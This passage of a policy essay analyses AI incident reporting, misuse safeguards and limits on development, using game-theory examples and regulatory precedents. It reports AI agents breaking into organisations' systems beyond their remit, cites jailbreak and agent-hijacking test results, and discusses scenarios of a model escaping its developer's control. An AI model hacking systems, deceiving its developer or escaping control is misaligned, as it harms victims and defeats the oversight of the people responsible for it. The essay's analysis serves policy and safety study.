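Suppose six developers each have one incident per year. Reporting an incident takes 5 units of value from the developer that reports it, through staff time, embarrassment and lawyers' fees, and gives 2 units to each of the other five.

If reports are open to everyone, a developer can read the others' reports whether or not it publishes its own. It would lose 5 by publishing and gain nothing, so nobody publishes. Yet each report would have been worth a combined 10 to the other five developers. If all six had published, each would have gained 10 from the others' reports and lost 5 by publishing its own, for a net gain of 5.

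Suppose the developers form a club that shares reports only with members that contribute them. If all six join and report, each nets 5, whereas a developer that stayed out would get 0. Joining is therefore self-enforcing and needs no treaty. The table shows the payoffs in smaller clubs, and the payoff to a member that hides its own incident while the others report theirs.

| Members of the club | Payoff to a member that reports | Payoff to a member that hides its incident |
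|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 4 |

Joining the club is worthwhile for a developer only if it expects at least three others to take part. The organisers can deal with this by waiting until four developers have signed before starting the exchange.

Hiding incidents is a harder problem, because the other members can't tell whether a member had no incidents or hid one. A member that hides an incident can still read the other five reports, and it nets 10 instead of 5. If all six members reason this way, none of them will report anything.

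The club could expel any member it catches hiding an incident. A member gains 5 by hiding one and loses 5 a year if expelled, so even a modest chance of detection deters a patient member from hiding, as in Harstad's treaty model. But if the others expel a member that would have reported in future, they each lose 2 a year, so they will be tempted to forgive it.

A legal duty to report helps because a regulator can fine a developer without losing access to its reports. The duty also covers developers that would rather not join a club. If the regulator detects one hidden incident in ten, a fine above 50 makes reporting the cheaper choice, but if it detects one in a hundred, the fine has to exceed 500. Without outside checks, such as auditors who can read a developer's logs, the fine has to be implausibly large.

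### What companies disclosed in 2026

The year's incidents are a rough test of this reasoning. Companies disclosed some of them, although under the simplest version of the model they would have disclosed none.

| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, a platform for publishing AI models | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it |
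| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | June | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September | OpenAI acknowledged its agents' role |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | 30 July | Anthropic disclosed the breaches |
| Google's breach | May | September | Google confirmed it after a press report |

Hugging Face took three days to disclose the attack. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had gone public, and published a technical report on 26 August. The delays were much longer in the other cases. At least 72 days passed before the Australian government learned about the portal, at least 91 between Anthropic's earliest breach and its announcement, and at least 93 before Google's confirmation. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions the Australian portal as one of several websites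 that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked.

These delays include both the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. A legal deadline that runs from the day of discovery limits only the second, so it does nothing to make a company look for incidents.

The fastest disclosure came from the victim, which had customers to protect and somebody else to blame. A developer that expects its victim or a journalist to disclose an incident also has a reason to report it first. If late exposure would do the developer four times as much harm as reporting now, it is better off reporting whenever it thinks the chance of exposure is above one in four. This may be why some companies came forward without the threat of a penalty, although outsiders could not distinguish this motive from a sincere wish to warn others.

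These four cases can't show how often companies report incidents, because the list leaves out incidents that stayed hidden. But they suggest that voluntary disclosure is too slow to serve as a warning. Other developers can still learn from a report that comes after three months, but by then victims can no longer limit the damage.

### Nuclear accidents, epidemics and plane crashes

Older industries have tried both binding duties and voluntary reports.

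| Regime | Duty | Deadline | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | A state tells affected countries about a release that may cross its border and matter there | "Forthwith" | Monitoring stations abroad |
| International Health Regulations (2005) | A state tells the World Health Organization (WHO) about events that may become an international emergency | 24 hours after assessing the event | Doctors, journalists, other governments |
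| Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation | The country where a plane crashes tells the others concerned and investigates | "Minimum of delay"; a final report within a year if possible | Passengers' families, the airline, the manufacturer's government |
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System (1976) | None: pilots and others report voluntarily | 10 days, to qualify for protection from penalties | Often nobody |

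None of the three international regimes fines a state for staying silent. They rely mostly on the last column.

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing in public until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had found contamination and traced it to the east. Governments adopted the notification convention on 26 September, five months after the accident, and it entered into force a month later. The convention does not require anyone to run a safer reactor. Governments can evidently agree on a binding treaty quickly when a disaster has just shown the need for it and the obligation is easy to meet.

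The convention also leaves each state to judge whether a release could matter to its neighbours. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, at levels too low to harm anyone there. No country declared an accident. Masson and colleagues concluded in a 2019 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the likely source was in the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant. Russia denied this. Whether the release met the convention's threshold is arguable, but a duty with such a vague trigger is easy to avoid, even when many other countries detect the release.

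The nuclear industry also handles the three goods separately, much as the theory would suggest. Countries rate the severity of accidents on a common seven-level scale, which no treaty requires them to use. A separate reporting system collects lessons from plant operators and shares them only with participating countries. Of the three goods, only urgent warning is a treaty obligation.

The health regulations set a more precise deadline and deal better with governments that don't report. WHO may ask a government to confirm unofficial reports, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. On 31 December 2019, WHO's staff in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked for information on 1 January, and according to its own timeline, Chinese officials provided it on 3 January. The government missed the deadline and WHO had no penalty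 to impose, but WHO already knew about the cases from the notice.

Countries can suffer for reporting honestly. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from the region. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its advanced genetic sequencing. In terms of the six-developer example, the other countries increased the penalty for reporting after they had read the report. The next country to find a variant may be less willing to report it.

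Plane crashes can seldom be concealed, so the duty is mainly about what happens afterwards. Annex 13 states that the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. But IATA, the airlines' trade association, found that states had published final reports for little more than half of the accidents between 2018 and 2023.

Near misses are different because usually only the crew knows about them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The American aviation regulator set up a reporting programme in 1975, found that pilots did not trust it with reports of their own mistakes, and handed the programme to NASA the next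 year. NASA removes the names, and the regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The programme has collected more than two million reports.

When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the incident resembles those covered by the first three regimes, because the victim may notice. An agent's misbehavior inside its developer's own network is more like a near miss. Nobody outside will detect it, so others will learn of it only if the developer has a reason to volunteer the information or gives an auditor access to its logs.

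### Who has to report AI incidents now

The strictest reporting duties are regional. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Under the code of practice that most leading developers use to comply, the deadline for a first report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to health or property. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

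California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The office can keep the reports out of public records. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. If the state detected one hidden incident in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

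The definitions are narrower than the headlines of 2026 might suggest. California's covers incidents such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that enters a foreign government's data portal without hurting anyone may well fall outside the definitions. Even if it counted, the developer would have to report it to an office in Sacramento, not to the government whose portal was entered. Neither the EU nor the state laws require anyone to warn a government outside the jurisdiction that wrote them.

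The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has been working on the common format. Its 2025 framework has 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory for anyone using it. A non-binding text suits this work because governments have little reason to undermine a reporting format. The OECD also tracks incidents, but it finds them in news reports, so a good format will not reveal incidents that companies have not disclosed.

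Developers have built something like the club in the example. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Developers have a reason to join because outsiders do not get this information. But members of a private club cannot easily check that the others have told them everything, which is the weakness listed in the right-hand column of the table above. The Forum also had no Chinese members at the time.

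### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to fill the gap between governments. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, they agreed to an official AI dialogue when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first round alongside trade talks in New York. *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Caixin (财新网), dates those talks to 20 September.

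Days later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words. The White House described it in similar terms. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the dialogue is meant for the two countries to notify each other about threats from AI. The Straits Times quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line.

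Progress since then has been modest. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) still described the channel as something a coming dialogue would create. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. That understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In any case, it concerns military conduct rather than information sharing between governments.

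The promised second round of the AI dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from 聯合新聞網, part of Taiwan's United Daily News group, reports that the two sides had set it for 27 November. The Shenzhen summit itself therefore did little to move the September announcement beyond an agreement to have a channel.

A non-binding channel might be enough for accidents that one government could mistake for an attack by the other. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times also quotes, asked how either government would convince the other that it was not under deliberate attack if an AI agent got into sensitive infrastructure. Suppose that Washington would lose 5 by admitting such an accident. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that Beijing takes the intrusion for an attack and responds in a way that makes Washington lose 50, which is an expected loss of 10.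 Washington should therefore admit the accident even if no treaty requires it.

A hotline between presidents works only if Beijing believes Washington when it says an AI agent's attack was an accident. A government that had ordered a real attack would also want to call it an accident, so Washington needs to send evidence, such as logs that show what the agent was doing. Washington also has to know about the incident. If an American developer waits ten weeks to disclose it, Washington will have nothing to report during that time. The hotline therefore depends more on domestic reporting duties than on the wording of the agreement that sets it up.

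Incidents that stay inside one country are less promising candidates for sharing. Reporting a developer's near miss could save lives abroad, but it would reveal something about the model and bring the reporting country little in return, so self-interest is not a good argument for sharing it. Neither government has promised to share such cases.

### Deciding in advance what to do with a warning

A warning is useful only if the people who receive it can respond. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' safety policies focus on preventing disasters and include much less on coordinating with others if prevention fails. For example, they specify when a company should pause a release, but not what a cloud provider or a rival developer should do if a model copies itself out of the company's control. These companies might not discuss how to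 respond until a crisis has begun.

Mengesha attributes the gap partly to free riding. Preparedness benefits many parties, but the company that holds staff in reserve or slows a release bears the cost. Companies may also prefer to stay vague about their plans because doing so preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

The paper proposes a registry run by a public authority:

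1. An independent panel writes scenarios, such as a model that has escaped but is not improving itself.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file an "if-then" plan. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. The registry compares the plans and looks for gaps or conflicts.
4. Drills and real incidents lead to better scenarios.

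The general public might see the scenarios but not the plans. To discourage empty promises, participants could post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Participants with good plans could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power.

Mengesha suggests that transparency may improve coordination substantially even without a legal commitment. This seems right for the plans, since a developer wants to know if its cloud provider intends to cut off a runaway model within an hour, and neither gains by misleading the other. The claim is less convincing for the incidents meant to trigger the plans, because a company can save itself trouble by hiding one. The registry is also only a proposal, so no one yet knows whether companies would file useful plans or bland ones.

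### Would mandatory reports drive incidents underground?

Critics of mandatory reporting say that it punishes honesty. They expect lawyers to tell engineers to write less down, and companies to look less hard for problems they would have to report. The six-developer numbers show that this worry is reasonable. If lawsuits and fines raise the cost of a report from 5 to 50, a regulator that catches one hidden incident in ten has to threaten a penalty above 500 instead of 50.

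The same arithmetic supports the aviation industry's approach. If confidentiality and limited immunity reduce a developer's loss from reporting to 1, a fine above 10 is enough. A regulator can also treat late reports much more harshly than prompt ones, and can require developers to keep logs and monitor their agents, so that failing to look for incidents is itself a violation.

But NASA's method is harder to copy in AI because there are only a handful of leading developers. An unnamed pilot could be any of hundreds of thousands of people, but competitors could easily identify an unnamed company whose agents attacked a well-known platform. Reports could still be kept confidential from the public, and developers could still receive immunity from some penalties, since that doesn't depend on anonymity. Even in aviation, the system's protection does not extend to accidents or crimes.

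Incident reports can also expose secrets. A detailed report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, or show a rival how capable a model is. Staggering disclosure solves part of this problem. The victim and the authorities need to know at once that something has happened and how to contain it, and the developer's wish for confidentiality should not delay notice to the victim. Other developers can wait for the technical findings until the weakness is fixed.

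What rival governments can share will probably depend on how much detail is involved. The Indian Express column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* calls for mandatory cross-border incident reporting and describes the US-China channel as the minimum foundation for it. The column cites the UN's voluntary 2015 norms on cyberattacks, which include responsible reporting of vulnerabilities, as evidence that rules without enforcement can still build habits of consultation.

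Habits are probably enough for the format and may help with the pool of reports. Urgent warnings need a firmer commitment, because governments are most tempted to stay silent when a warning is due. A short treaty could require a government to warn another as soon as it learns that an AI system under its jurisdiction has caused, or is about to cause, serious harm in the other's country. The treaty would need a clearer trigger than the 1986 nuclear convention has, a named contact in each capital, and domestic laws that require developers to tell their own governments within hours. The warning would not have to disclose how the model works, so governments would be agreeing to much less than if they opened the whole pool of reports to a rival.

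## Misuse controls

A warning can limit damage that an AI system is already doing. Misuse controls come earlier and make it harder for people to use AI for cyberattacks, biological weapons and similar purposes. There are four main kinds:

- Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and add filters that block dangerous questions and answers.
- Developers, and other companies that run models for customers, check who those customers are and ban people who keep asking for help with weapons.
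- Developers protect a model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft, since a thief could run the model without the filters.
- Companies outside AI check orders for things that a misuser needs besides advice, such as synthetic DNA.

Someone who wants to misuse AI can choose which company to approach, so one company's safeguards may only send them to a less careful company. Blomquist and colleagues apply the weakest-link rule to AI safety for a similar reason. They suggest prioritizing basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every country where companies develop or deploy AI.

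### Five models and a determined misuser

Suppose five models are above the danger threshold, the level of capability at which a model could contribute to serious harm across borders. Four of them refuse 99% of harmful requests and the fifth refuses 50%. A determined misuser goes to the fifth and gets an answer half the time. That chance stays the same if the four careful developers spend heavily to reach 99.9%, but falls to 10% if the fifth reaches 90%.

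But finding the weakest model takes effort, and careless misusers use whatever model they already have. Suppose each picks one of the five at random. The table shows how often a harmful request succeeds.

| | Determined misuser | Careless misuser | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 10.8% | 30.4% |
| The four careful developers reach 99.9% | 50% | 10.1% | 30.0% |
| The fifth developer reaches 90% | 10% | 2.8% | 6.4% |

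The careful developers' extra work now helps, but far less than an improvement in the fifth model would. Misuse controls are therefore a weaker-link good, where the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count.

The table covers a single request. If a misuser can make ten independent attempts, a model that refuses 90% of requests will comply at least once 65% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has refused once will often refuse again. Even so, the fifth developer would also have to notice repeated attempts and close the account.

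Controls at later stages also help, because a misuser can choose among models but cannot skip the steps that come after the advice. If DNA suppliers stop 80% of dangerous orders, someone who relies on the fifth model succeeds 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the time, the same as if that model's refusal rate rose from 50% to 90%. A government with no influence over the fifth developer can therefore still reduce the risk. Later controls work better against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, which need no laboratory or deliveries.

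A model also has to be capable enough to be dangerous. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. But in a simulated attack on a company network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models got through 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. Whether Kimi K3 would count as another weak link in the example depends on where governments set the threshold.

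Good safeguards on the leading models are worth having even if weaker models will catch up. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) calls the time these safeguards gain an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare before a capability becomes cheap and widely available. The buffer may be short, since UK AISI estimates that open-weight models now match the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

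### How far safeguards differ

UK AISI's experts needed ten minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one leading model and more than seven hours to defeat those of another released six months later. They eventually found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. Safeguards improved much more slowly outside biology and for open-weight models.

UK AISI found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The company's effort on defences mattered most.

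In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models. It ran the same automated attacks on each and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a method that reliably got past the safeguards. For two models, the cost was less than $300 each. FAR.AI found no such method for the other two, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. All four models came from American companies, so weak safeguards are not only a foreign problem. The estimates measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards with FAR.AI's tools, not whether the answers would have enabled anyone to cause harm.

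Tests of Chinese models have found large gaps as well. In 2025, NIST tried a common jailbreaking technique on several models and reported that DeepSeek's most secure one went along with 94% of openly malicious requests, while American reference models did so for only 8%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused the practical work of developing an attack. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

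CAISI is an American government body assessing foreign competitors. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, without any filters that Z.ai may use in its own service, but tested the American models as the public gets them, filters included. The comparison fairly shows what a misuser could find, because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that anyone can run the same way. It is weaker evidence of how careful Z.ai is with its own customers.

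The pattern was similar for related attacks that take over somebody else's AI agent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, a safety company, in which these attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against the best model and 94.3% of the time against the worst. Open-weight models generally did worse.

The charity Tech Against Terrorism found less variation among models. All but two of the 134 it tested in October 2026 gave information useful for a mass-casualty attack or for building deadly weapons, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Many of those models are probably too weak to add much to what an attacker could find elsewhere. But if so many fail, a minimum standard would require work from nearly every developer.

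Developers also publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's test results and safeguards, but readers cannot easily use them to compare companies. FAR.AI points out that developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which shows improvement but not whether the model is secure. Z.ai reported no results on safeguard benchmarks for GLM-5.2. The policy institute GovAI argues in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It wants developers to report results on shared benchmarks separately for each way they offer a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

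A common test would also have to count the harmless requests a model refuses, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines both rates. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which should make it easier for governments to agree on.

### Unable or unwilling

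A developer may fall below a minimum because it can't meet it or because it would rather not, and these call for different remedies.

Suppose that good safeguards are worth 6 to a developer because they earn customers' trust and reduce lawsuits. A small developer would have to spend 10 to build them, so it would lose 4. A large developer could build them for 3 but would also lose 8 in business from users who dislike refusals, leaving it 5 worse off, so neither developer builds them.

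Now suppose that other companies or governments share their filters and test tools, which cuts the cost to 2 for both developers. The small developer gains 4 and adopts the safeguards. The large one would still lose 4, so it won't adopt them without a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a market. A penalty without the tools might also get the small developer to adopt the safeguards, but if that developer doesn't have the 10 to spend, the penalty will drive it out of business.

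A developer unwilling to adopt misuse controls has more reason to hold out as others comply, because users who dislike refusals have fewer alternatives. As with lax ship registries, assuring the developer that others will comply therefore doesn't help. More precise filters might help, because most of the users a developer loses have harmless purposes and object only to refusals that make no sense.

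The evidence suggests unwillingness more than inability, at least among large companies. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known type, and that other developers already use defences against each one. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but by July 2026 investors valued it at about $65 billion, so it could probably have raised the money for safeguards. But the best safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, and a company with enough money may still lack the specialists.

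Offering a developer free tools and expert advice is one practical way to find out whether cost is the main reason it lacks misuse controls. If it turns down the help, or accepts it and changes nothing, cost was not the main problem.

Developers and their governments already have a reason to protect model weights from theft, because both want to keep valuable models out of rivals' hands. But many developers may be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service, and no developer bears all the harm a theft causes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty for advanced models that would include audits of information security. Audits would help developers that overestimate their defences, but a country may not want foreigners to learn where its leading company is vulnerable.

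Securing a model's weights against theft doesn't help once its developer has published them. Anyone running an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't fix copies that others have downloaded. UK AISI cites early evidence that leaving harmful material out of the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, but it does not yet know how well this works in practice.

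### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA from specialised suppliers. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, considers whether the customer looks suspicious, and fills, delays or rejects the order. As AI makes it easier to design a pathogen, this check on physical material becomes more valuable.

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that many large suppliers screen voluntarily, but that a single lax supplier can let anyone avoid screening. About 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, so American rules alone would leave a large gap.

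On 5 November 2026 the United States replaced its voluntary guidance on synthetic DNA with a requirement for some buyers. Researchers with federal money will have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders, according to a *Science* report cited in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days.

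Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, though he doubted that NIST, which has to run the system, would get enough money. Other biosecurity experts pointed to vague wording, machines already in laboratories, and ways to alter DNA without ordering it. The policy covers only federally funded scientists. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that Congress could extend it to all buyers using existing text.

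Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will start screening every customer anyway. Whether they do depends on how the rule treats orders that aren't federally funded. Suppose a supplier has 100 orders, 40 of them from federally funded laboratories. Each order brings in 10 before screening, and screening costs 2 per order. The supplier earns 600 if it screens nobody and loses the 40 orders, 800 if it screens everybody, and 920 if it screens only the 40. It would screen everybody only if approval required it, or if most of the cost lay in setting up the system rather than in checking each order.

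A condition of this kind could also work abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the American market may spread screening around the world without multilateral diplomacy. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. But as with AI models, a supplier with enough customers elsewhere could ignore the American rules.

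ChinaTalk proposes that the US and China discuss screening of DNA orders in their AI talks, since neither government has a strong reason to oppose it and the burden falls mostly on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers. It seems right that neither government has much reason to object, since both countries would suffer in a pandemic. But suppliers save money by screening less, so each government would have to enforce screening by its own suppliers.

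### Three ways to set a minimum for everyone

Governments have tried to close weak links before, by treaty, by order of the UN Security Council, and by recommendation.

| | Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | Security Council Resolution 1540 | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Form** | Treaty of 1980, amended in 2005 | Binding decision of 2004 | Non-binding recommendations, first issued in 1990 |
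| **Whom it covers** | States that join | All UN members | More than 200 countries and territories that have committed to it |
| **Who checks** | Advisers, if a state invites them | A committee that reviews national measures | Officials from other countries, who visit and publish a report |
| **What a laggard faces** | No fixed penalty | No fixed penalty | A public list, and extra checks by banks |
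| **Record** | Wide membership, little public evidence on compliance | Nearly universal reporting, incomplete laws | Large improvement in laws, much weaker results |

The nuclear convention originally covered material in international transport. In 2005 its members agreed to extend it to material in domestic use or storage and to protecting nuclear plants from sabotage. The amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the members and entered into force only in 2016. More than 160 states have joined the convention and more than 130 have accepted the amendment, but North Korea has joined neither. The convention also leaves out military stocks, which contain most of the world's weapons-usable material.

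It is hard to say how well members comply, because nobody has a right to inspect them. Encouragingly, the number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from more than 50 in the early 1990s to 22. Much of this fall came from programmes that helped countries convert their reactors and ship the material away, often at American expense. Such help is the remedy when countries are unable to comply, and it removed weak links instead of trying to guard them.

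Resolution 1540 took effect without waiting for ratification. In April 2004, after the discovery of a Pakistani scientist's black market in nuclear technology, the Security Council ordered every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, and to secure related materials and control their export. Some governments complained that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for the whole world.

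More than 180 of the 193 UN members have sent the Council's committee at least one report, but many still lack some of the required laws, and the gaps are larger for biological materials than for nuclear ones. Some governments have few officials who could write or enforce such laws. The committee puts them in touch with countries that offer help, but it has no penalties for governments that choose not to act.

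The resolution arguably already obliges states to keep dangerous synthetic DNA away from terrorists, although it doesn't mention screening. A similar resolution for AI models would require the consent of all five permanent members, including the United States and China. They might agree on keeping models away from terrorists, which would require them to give up little. They would be less likely to accept minimum safeguards that the Council could use against their own companies.

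The Financial Action Task Force is the strongest counterexample to the view that weakest-link goods need a treaty. Criminals move money through the country with the weakest checks, much as someone determined to misuse AI turns to the model with the weakest safeguards. The G7 countries set up the task force in 1989, and it now has about 40 members. Its recommendations against money laundering, and later against terrorist financing, are not binding under international law.

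Enforcement works roughly as follows:

1. Officials from other countries assess a country's laws and how well they work.
2. A country with serious weaknesses gets time to correct them.
3. If it does too little, the task force puts it on a "grey list" with an agreed plan of action.
4. Banks elsewhere treat its customers as riskier, which makes transactions slower and more expensive.
5. For the worst cases there is a "black list", and members may restrict business with the country.

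Kida and Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. South Africa rushed two laws through in late 2022 to avoid the list but was listed anyway, and it had to complete 22 required actions before the task force removed it in October 2025. A 2022 review by the task force found that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, compared with 36% in 2012.

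The rules have done less to stop money laundering. In the same review, about half of the countries had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% were getting good results from them. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of laundered money. The task force's record shows that governments can get minimum rules adopted almost everywhere without a treaty, but adoption alone doesn't make the rules work.

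The pressure is also uneven. A list works best against countries that need access to the big financial centres. It does little to North Korea, which the financial system had largely shut out already. It works worst against the countries where those centres are. In 2016 the task force gave the United States its lowest rating on company ownership, but never put it on the grey list.

### A task force for AI safeguards

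Something similar for AI would start with a common test and visits by foreign experts. Cloud companies, app stores and large buyers would play the role of the banks by treating listed models with more suspicion. FAR.AI has published a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards", drawn entirely from defences that developers already use, and suggests that governments could require it in public procurement. Tech Against Terrorism wants companies that host or sell models to keep modified copies that fail an independent test out of search results, and to check the identity of anyone who wants them.

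None of this requires a treaty, and only a few companies would have to cooperate. The list would be weak against open-weight models and companies with large home markets, as would any threat to a developer's sales. Two of the four models FAR.AI tested were weak and came from American companies, so the United States would also have to accept a list that might include its own firms. The financial task force's treatment of the United States is not a good precedent.

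Misusers can use a published list to find weak models, a drawback the financial version shares. In the five-model example, a harmful request succeeded 30.4% of the time when half the misusers were careless. If a public list sends all of them to the fifth model, the figure rises to 50%. The list then does more harm than good unless the fifth developer starts refusing at least 70% of harmful requests. An AI task force should therefore tell the developer first, give it a deadline of weeks, and publish only if the developer does nothing. This would mean buyers learn about a weakness a little later.

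### Open research and poorer countries

A universal minimum may fall hardest on people who had no part in creating the risk. Blomquist and colleagues report that developing countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to their own AI industries, and that promises of future abundance will not overcome this concern. They also warn that countries without a voice in the rules could lose the early benefits of AI and influence over later decisions. Similarly, the financial task force's few dozen members write rules for the whole world, and some banks have responded by dropping customers in poor countries instead of checking them. This has made it harder for migrants to send money home and for charities to operate.

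One reply is that the minimum should apply only above the danger threshold, which few developers in poorer countries are near. That works only if the threshold is set sensibly. In the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations used in training. A single modern AI chip can perform 10²¹ operations in about a month, so a rule set there would cover many university projects, while 10²⁵ operations would take the same chip roughly 800 years.

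Shared tools and money can cover much of the remaining cost, and rich countries have a selfish reason to provide them if weak safeguards abroad endanger their own citizens. They can also give poorer countries more time to comply, as the Montreal Protocol did. More time is reasonable for a country that is still building a regulator, but it is harder to defend for a model already above the threshold, because people could misuse the model during the transition period.

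A biologist studying a virus to make a vaccine may ask the same questions as someone who wants to spread it. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends giving vetted researchers access to models with fewer restrictions, along with extra oversight. This helps scientists at well-known institutions most, because a researcher at a small university in a poor country may find it much harder to prove who she is. A fair scheme would need local bodies that could vouch for her.

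Help and extra time cannot fully answer the objection for open-weight models. If users can remove any safeguard, a strict minimum standard for models above the danger threshold amounts to a ban on publishing their weights. Scientists could no longer study the most capable models without a company's permission, and poorer countries would depend more on foreign suppliers. Developers could publish such models only if training without dangerous material worked, or if later controls such as DNA screening made the models' help far less useful.

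## Limits on the pace and scale of development

Safeguards have to be ready before dangerous models are, and developers could gain time to prepare them by building more capable models more slowly. Limits on pace and limits on scale are both mutual-restraint goods. A limit on pace restricts how fast models may improve, and a limit on scale caps an input, usually the computing power a developer uses to train a model.

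Many people consider limits on the pace and scale of development the clearest case for a treaty. A developer that continues while its rivals hold back wins customers, and its government may gain a military advantage. As in the three-country restraint game, each party has an incentive to cheat even if everyone else complies. An announcement or a shared standard would not remove that incentive. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the AI companies' position in the same way.

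But the payoffs in the restraint game were assumed. A developer that races may also be harmed by the disaster it helps cause, and if that is likely enough, racing may not be in its interest.

### When rivals would slow down by themselves

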